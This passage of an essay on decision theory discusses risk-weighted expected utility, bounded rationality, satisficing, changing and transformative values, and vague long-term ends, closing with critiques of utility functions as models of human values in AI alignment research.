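People who keep Allais's preferences can defend them with a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that an agent must decide how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far a chance of something better makes up for the risk of something worse. Expected-utility theory fixes the answer to the third question by weighting every outcome by its probability, but Buchak thinks the agent may answer it herself.

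Number the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery is

REU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much, and adds each possible gain in utility multiplied by r(pᵢ). The function r never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

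If r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990. In the second pair, 2A is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.012 and 2B is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020. Someone with these values therefore prefers 1A and 2B, without any false beliefs about the odds. Prospect theory uses a similar function to describe how people respond to probabilities, but Buchak's r represents an attitude that she thinks a rational person may have.

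The mathematician's best plan, to do research but stop if two years pass without a promising sign, has an expected utility of 3.4. With r(p) = p², it is worth only 0.9² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.5 + 0.2² × 10.5 = 1.55. Teaching is still worth 2, because its outcome is certain. With this attitude she should therefore teach, though her utilities and probabilities have not changed.

Some critics reply that a person who dislikes risk can count her dislike as part of the outcomes, as with regret, and then maximise expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this reply and says that a desire for predictability is not incoherent. Buchak answers that a person may care about the spread of possible results as a whole without feeling anything in particular when she gets one of them. This seems true of some cautious people.

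Another reply appeals to the long run. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, the share of tails will fall between 45 and 55 per cent with probability 0.999. An agent who faces many independent gambles of moderate size will therefore almost certainly do better in total by maximising expected utility each time. But a mathematician chooses how to spend a given decade only once, and a good average over many careers would not make up for a bad result in her own.

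The objection from later choices is harder to answer. Suppose the agent who prefers 1A can learn, before she chooses, whether her ticket is one of the 89. If it is not, she chooses between 1 million for certain, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of 5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she would gamble. Before she looks, the plan to look and then gamble amounts to taking 1B, which she likes less than 1A, so she should refuse the information even though it is free. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, as long as she can ignore what she learns. Buchak accepts that a risk-averse person may sometimes do well to turn down free evidence.

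Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different difficulty in 2017. Allais's example treats a million dollars as an outcome, but someone who wins a million may go on to live well or badly. If outcomes are complete histories, 1A is itself a lottery over many possible lives, and no option is certain. Thoma and Weisberg show that, on one natural way of filling in these lives, Buchak's formula no longer favours the cautious choice. Her theory handles Allais's preferences most easily when outcomes leave out the rest of the agent's life, which the formula must include.

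### Failures of the description and of the standard

An economist who wants to predict behaviour can count every systematic violation against the model, including those people would correct if they noticed them. The model can still be a good approximation where violations are small. It does fairly well with the Dutch budgets and badly with Allais's choices, where its prediction is wrong for most people in some experiments.

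A violation that the person herself wants to undo does not count against the model as a standard. Contradictory budget choices are violations of this kind, since they leave her with less than she could have had by her own ranking. So are most violations of transitivity, if people's readiness to correct them is a guide. Choosing L2 over L1 is also a mistake for someone who wants only the money. If she also wants to avoid regret, the experimenter's description of the outcomes has left out something she cares about.

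Completeness is more vulnerable. Some people pay to avoid a choice, or say that they cannot rank the options, and the money-pump argument gives them no compelling reason to form a ranking. Their behaviour therefore counts against both the prediction that people satisfy completeness and the claim that reason requires it.

Independence remains in dispute, and more surveys of what people choose won't settle it. Someone who keeps 1A and 2B after studying the ticket table must either accept that she would sometimes refuse free information or resolve to stick to a plan she would later like to abandon. Savage would count either as a reason to change her mind. If she thinks a guaranteed million is worth doing one or the other, the axiom itself gives her no further reason to give up the million.

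## Limited and changing agents, and alternatives to maximisation

A person could accept every axiom and still be unable to choose as the ideal agent does. The mathematician, for example, has far more histories and strategies to compare than the five rows of her table show.

### Too many histories

*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a hypothetical robot with beliefs and desires about only 50 logically independent propositions. Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and the robot needs a probability and a utility for each. Adding time makes the problem worse, because a world that can be in any of 100 states at each step can take 100¹⁰ different courses over ten steps.

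The robot needs far fewer numbers if its world and its wants have a simple structure. If it cares about only 20 of the propositions, and the value it puts on each does not depend on the others, forty numbers describe its utilities. If the probability of each state depends only on the state before it, by the same rule at every step, about 10,000 probabilities can replace those of all 100¹⁰ courses. Computer scientists often make assumptions like these, and usually add that value is a discounted sum over time. But a discounted sum cannot represent the preferences of someone who wants her life to keep improving, and if she adopts one to make the calculation manageable, she will be maximising something other than what she wants.

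Savage called the complete problem the grand world, and the simplified problems that people actually reason about small worlds. Reasoning in a small world can lead to a bad choice because of what it leaves out. Suppose a rival is working on the same conjecture and would publish first in half of the cases where the mathematician finds a proof. If she scores coming second at 3, the average for P falls from 12 to 7.5. The attempt that never stops is then worth 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6, less than teaching. She can add the rival to her table once she thinks of him, but she can't check in advance that she has thought of everything that matters.

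Even a small problem may require more reasoning than a person can do. Suppose you offer someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. She only has to say "181 and 457", and this answer follows from arithmetic she already accepts, so an ideal agent would collect the money. Similarly, two ideal chess players would know the result before the first move, because either one player can force a win or both can force a draw, as Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913.

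### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, he wanted economists to stop assuming perfect rationality and to study choosers with only the information and computing power that real organisms have. Such a chooser can satisfice, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

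In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. Suppose a woman is looking for a house. Each house she views is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes 2 points' worth of her time and trouble.

| Rule | Average score of the house | Average cost of viewings | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first house | 50 | 2 | 48 |
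| Buy the first that scores at least 60 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Buy the first that scores at least 70 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| Buy the first that scores at least 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Buy the first that scores at least 90 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| View 20 houses and buy the best | 95.2 | 40 | 55.2 |

The best threshold is 80. If she has found a house that scores 80, another viewing has a 0.2 chance of finding a better one, which would score 10 points more on average. The expected gain is 2, which is what the viewing costs. A buyer who maximises net value therefore also takes the first house that is good enough. But to calculate her threshold, she has to know the range of scores and the cost of searching, while a satisficer can pick a threshold without knowing either. In this example, a satisficer who picks 60 or 90 loses only 5 points.

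Schmidtz insists that the two buyers are following different rules even if they stop at the same house. The satisficer stops because the house is satisfactory, not because she has calculated that further search isn't worthwhile. Schmidtz describes a colleague who listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house with at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 per cent, so he bought it. Schmidtz also allows a satisficer to change her standard as she learns about the market, since a buyer who holds out for a score of 80 will never stop searching if no house in town scores above 75.

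Is being good enough ever a sufficient reason to choose something? In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum describes a seller who accepts $150,000 for her house although she could probably get more by waiting. This seems reasonable, but if a buyer offered her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, it would be absurd to take the lower offer, even though it is just as good as before. Holding out for a better offer takes time and causes anxiety, whereas choosing the higher of two offers does not. A defender of maximisation can therefore say that the seller satisfices about the price in order to maximise overall.

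### The cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis applies expected-utility maximisation to thinking itself. Psychologists who use it compare ways of making a decision by the expected utility of the choices they lead to, minus a penalty for the time and effort they take. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers model human values, recommends it as an account of human mistakes. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning when time is short.

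Assuming that a person's mistakes come from saving effort could help an observer work out what she wants. If he allows for any kind of mistake, he cannot rule out that she is trying to frustrate her own preferences and failing. The narrower assumption lets him dismiss that hypothesis and give more weight to choices she thought about for longer.

However, finding the best way to think also takes thought. Savage discussed someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the effort outweighed the prize. Suppose the prize is £10. A guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so it is worth £1. She thinks the effort of computing the digit is equally likely to be worth £5 or £15. Computing it would therefore gain her nothing on average, so she should guess.

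But suppose she could first find out, for £1, how hard the computation is. She would then compute the digit only if doing so cost £5. Her average gain would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = £2, so she should find out. Working this out took effort too, and she might have asked beforehand whether that effort was worthwhile. If she must answer every such question before acting, she will never act. Savage suspected that trying to allow for the effort of thinking in his theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

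She can end the regress by using some method without first showing that it is the best one. People do this all the time with methods they have learned or inherited. A psychologist can later work out how well those methods perform, so the regress doesn't show that all ways of thinking are equally good. But the person deciding has to rely at some point on a method she hasn't evaluated, so resource rationality cannot be a complete guide for her.

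### Experiences that change what a person wants

Sometimes a person cannot yet know what a history is worth to her, and more computing power would not help. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of life's largest choices are like this. A woman deciding whether to have her first child does not know what being a parent will be like and cannot find out by imagining it, so she can't score the histories in which she has a child by thinking about how they would feel. Even if she could, becoming a parent might change what she cares about most, and with it the values behind her score.

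An expected-utility theorist can answer that not knowing a utility is just another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the woman scores a life without children at 4. From what parents tell her, she estimates a 0.7 chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected utility is 5.5, so she should have a child. Paul worries that people want to make such choices by imagining their own future lives, whereas with this method the woman would rely on reports from strangers. Paul suggests that she decide by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, including who she would become.

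The theorist's answer deals well with the woman's ignorance but not with the change in her values. Parents can tell her how glad they are to have children, but they are judging by values they acquired as parents. If she now prefers a life without children but would be glad of a child once she had one, she has two rankings, and she cannot learn from parents which one to use.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating such changes as the result of a single decision. People often work for years to acquire values they don't yet have. A student who finds classical music dull may take a class because she wants to learn to love it. She doesn't yet appreciate the music, so she can't be acting on the value she now finds in it. If she only wanted the course credit, she would be content to pass without ever enjoying a symphony. Callard thinks the student acts on a reason that she only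 partly grasps and expects to understand better as she learns.

A utility function over world histories can give a high score to histories in which the student comes to love music, since a history includes what people value. But she would have to choose that score now, when she knows least about what the music is worth. She could treat it as an estimate and revise it later, which seems close to what Callard describes. She would then be using the model to act on her values while still learning what they should be, and the axioms contain no rule for that kind of learning.

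### Averaging over past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person score each option by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the mathematician has dreamed of doing research since she was at school, but knows that she would come to love teaching if she taught. She gives her three selves equal weight. In the table, "research" means the plan to stop after two years if there is no promising sign.

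| Whose utilities | Teaching | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Her past self | 1 | 5 |
| Her present self | 2 | 3.4 |
| The future self she would become on that path | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3.8 |

By her present utilities she should choose research, but the average favours teaching.

The main objection is that different selves may have no common scale. If we halve all the teacher's utilities, they still represent the same preferences. But the 9 becomes 4.5, the average for teaching falls to 2.5, and the advice changes to research. The mathematician could set a common scale if she knew of something, such as relief from toothache, that she would want equally strongly throughout her life. She can't tell from her preferences alone whether there is such a thing, for the same reason that she can't tell from preferences alone whether she wants something more strongly than another person does.

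Averaging also counts the values of selves she now rejects. Suppose an operation would make her care only about counting floor tiles, and tile-counting would then be worth 100 to her. If her past and present selves each score that life at −10, the average is about 27, so by averaging she should have the operation. She can avoid this by giving little weight to selves she disapproves of. But then how much her future values count depends on her present values, and the average is no longer impartial between her selves.

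### When no single day matters

Maximising can also be hard when people's ends stay the same, because many ends are vague. Tenenbaum's example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves singing. Missing one run makes almost no difference to whether she will be ready, so on any given day she may reasonably prefer to sing. But if she sings instead of running every day, she will never run the marathon, which she wants more than any amount of singing. Tenenbaum concludes that her choices can be irrational as a whole even though no single choice is.

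Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, discusses a similar case from Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), in which someone wants to write a book. Suppose a writer has 1,000 free mornings. A good book is worth 2,000 to her and a morning off is worth 1. If she works every morning she is certain to finish the book, and if she never works she is certain not to. The 1,000 mornings of work therefore raise the expected value of the book from 0 to 2,000, an average of 2 per morning. At least one morning's work must be worth 2 or more, which is better than a morning off. So to hold both that every morning off is worth taking and that taking them all is a disaster, Tenenbaum has to deny that the writer has exact probabilities and utilities.

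Tenenbaum can reply that the writer has no such exact figures. Her aim is to write a good book, which doesn't determine how many mornings it takes or how good the book must be. A defender of the model might represent her with a family of utility functions, as with other incomplete preferences. Each function would have its own best number of mornings, perhaps 550 on one and 700 on another, and she could choose any number in between. This seems to describe her situation fairly, but it gives her a reason to work this morning only if she already has a schedule in mind.

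Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. At 0 she feels nothing. Each time she moves up one setting she receives $100,000, and she can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. So she prefers each setting to the one below it. But at 1,000 she would be in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Whatever setting she stops at, she prefers another, and because her preferences form a cycle, no utility function can represent them.

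Anyone who thinks she ought to maximise must say that one of her preferences is mistaken. Suppose each $100,000 payment is worth 1 unit and the pain at setting n costs her n²/900. Setting 450 is then best, with a total of 450 − 225 = 225, while the total at setting 1,000 is about −111. Moving from 450 to 451 adds slightly more than 1 unit of pain, so she should refuse. But she can't feel this extra pain, and it is strange to say that it outweighs $100,000. Yet a thousand such moves take her from comfort to agony, so the differences between settings must matter somehow. Two settings that feel the same side by side might also feel different when she compares each with a third. If so, she would have evidence against her preference for the higher one.

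Quinn thought she should decide in advance on a reasonable place to stop and then stop there. Tenenbaum reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He says that at any moment she may do what she most prefers or pass it up for a long-term end. She goes wrong only if she passes it up so rarely that she ends up with a result she finds unacceptable.

Andreou agrees that the self-torturer cannot maximise and need not be irrational for having such preferences, but she has two objections to Tenenbaum's account. First, there may be a moment at which the agent is irrational. Someone who has just turned on the oven is already making a cake, even if a fire stops her from finishing it. Likewise, a writer can be frittering away her life this morning, even if nothing she completes this morning is a mistake. Second, a satisfactory result isn't enough if a great one is available. If stopping at 0 would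 be satisfactory and stopping at 20 would be great, it is a mistake to stop at 0. Andreou proposes that when every option has a better alternative, the agent should choose one that is clearly in the highest category available, such as "great".

Andreou's rule still requires the self-torturer to refuse a trade she prefers. That was a serious objection to a plan to hold out for the free teaching contract, because the mathematician could give up her rule for comparing salaries instead. It is less serious here, because the self-torturer has no equally obvious preference to give up, and following her preferences at every step ends in agony.

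### Plans in place of a full ranking

Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how people keep to such decisions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. Someone who forms an intention settles a question and doesn't reopen it without good reason. Plans are also usually partial, which makes them far easier to form than a complete strategy. The mathematician can decide to do research for two years and then review her progress, without deciding what she will work on each week.

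A plan is especially useful when a person has no preference between two options. Andreou discusses Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who cannot rank becoming a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. Either choice requires a $200 purchase, and a $200 difference in cost is too small to make him prefer one to the other. He chooses football and buys the equipment. Ten minutes later he changes his mind, and now he needs a $200 DVD on fatherhood. Each choice was permissible, but together they wasted the $200 he spent on football equipment.

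Tenenbaum thinks Larry is irrational only if he changes his mind so often that his finances become unacceptable. Andreou thinks something has gone wrong even if he only ends up less well off than he could have been. Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences would also keep Larry in football, because fatherhood after paying $400 is worse than fatherhood after paying $200, which he has already turned down. Bratman's planner avoids the waste more simply, by not reopening the question when nothing has changed.

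*Bounded Rationality*, the textbook chapter, treats plans and habits as ways of maximising with little deliberation. If people dislike abandoning their plans, then following a plan will usually have the highest expected utility, and they needn't reconsider it unless they receive surprising news. This explains plans well when a person already had a ranking. Larry had none, so his plan would give him a reason to continue with one option rather than the other, which his utilities could not do.

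### The ideal as a limit

Few defenders of the model think that people can follow it exactly. *Why you must maximize expected utility* compares a perfect reasoner to a Carnot engine, a theoretical engine whose efficiency no real engine can surpass. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work. If a real engine converts 40 per cent, its designer knows how much it could still improve, and that a hotter source would raise the limit. Similarly, in the house search, a buyer who accepts the first house that scores 70 gets 78.3 out of a possible 80, so she has little reason to refine her rule.

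In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) objects to any attempt to understand real agents through an ideal. His first reason is that the ideal is often undefined. A person whose preferences are too disorderly to yield a utility function has no expected utility to maximise, so it makes no sense to ask how close she comes to the maximum. By contrast, any engine that works between two temperatures has a Carnot limit.

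Millgram's second argument assumes that being an agent is largely a matter of carrying on with what one has undertaken despite accidents and distractions. But what keeps an agent on course in one setting can hurt it in another. Planning works well in a stable society, but it helps little if someone is so poor that small unexpected bills keep wrecking her plans. An agent guided by how well things are going can find new goals when the old ones become pointless, but it can also become addicted to a drug. An ideal agent would have to do well in every setting, so it would have to keep changing what drives it. Millgram thinks we can't make sense of an agent that does this and still cares about the same undertaking. He recommends studying the different kinds of limited agent one by one, as botanists once studied plants.

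His first argument is the stronger one against the engine comparison, though it applies to some choices more than others. Comparing the house buyer's choice with a maximum is informative because she can put her options on a single scale. Larry has no such scale, and calling his choice a poor approximation to the ideal would not help him make it. The second argument depends on defining agency by persistence. A defender of expected utility can reject that definition, since the model's ideal agent gives up an undertaking whenever another strategy has a higher expected utility.

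### Utility as an approximation to human values

These difficulties have become practical because AI researchers use utility functions to represent what people want. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, researchers commonly infer a reward function from people's choices. They allow for some mistakes by assuming that the probability of a choice rises with its expected utility:

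P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the mathematician chooses between an attempt that never stops, worth 2.5, and teaching, worth 2, she makes the attempt 62 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 92 per cent of the time when β is 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this formula treats mistakes as random, whereas people also make systematic ones.

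Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, while a utility function records only the resulting preferences. They give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options well and still be unable to say which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. This model would explain why she prefers one option to another, which could help an observer predict what she would think of an option new to both of them.

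*On Goal-Models* raises a similar objection, using the case of people who have a vision of something they want to make. An architect may have a detailed idea of a great cathedral and keep adjusting her design towards it, yet be unable to say whether she would accept an even chance of one flawed cathedral over another. The essay calls its alternative to utility functions "fairly inchoate", and it doesn't explain how the architect should choose when she can't move towards her ideal in every respect at once.

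Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common these assumptions are. They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected the papers that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and annotated 94 that dealt with value alignment. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation.

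The last figure is partly due to where the search began, since training with human feedback usually involves maximising a reward. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is unsurprising. They also report that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but this is weaker evidence, because two annotators reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time.

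Smart and colleagues go further, saying that adopting this framework commits researchers to seeing values as individual, static and reducible to a single kind of good, and that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. Some researchers may use the model this way, but the model itself requires less. A utility function over world histories can give weight to other people's welfare, a community's traditions and many separate goods, and it can score a history partly by how a person's values develop. But it can't leave two goods unranked, or change as the person learns what matters.

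Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful approximations. A complete list of someone's preferences between possible histories would be impossibly long and give no guidance about a choice that wasn't on it, whereas a utility function is compact and can be applied to new cases. They think it works best within a limited setting, such as a particular task or role, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. The mathematician's five numbers may serve her well when she compares a research plan with a teaching post, even if she has no number for leaving her country.
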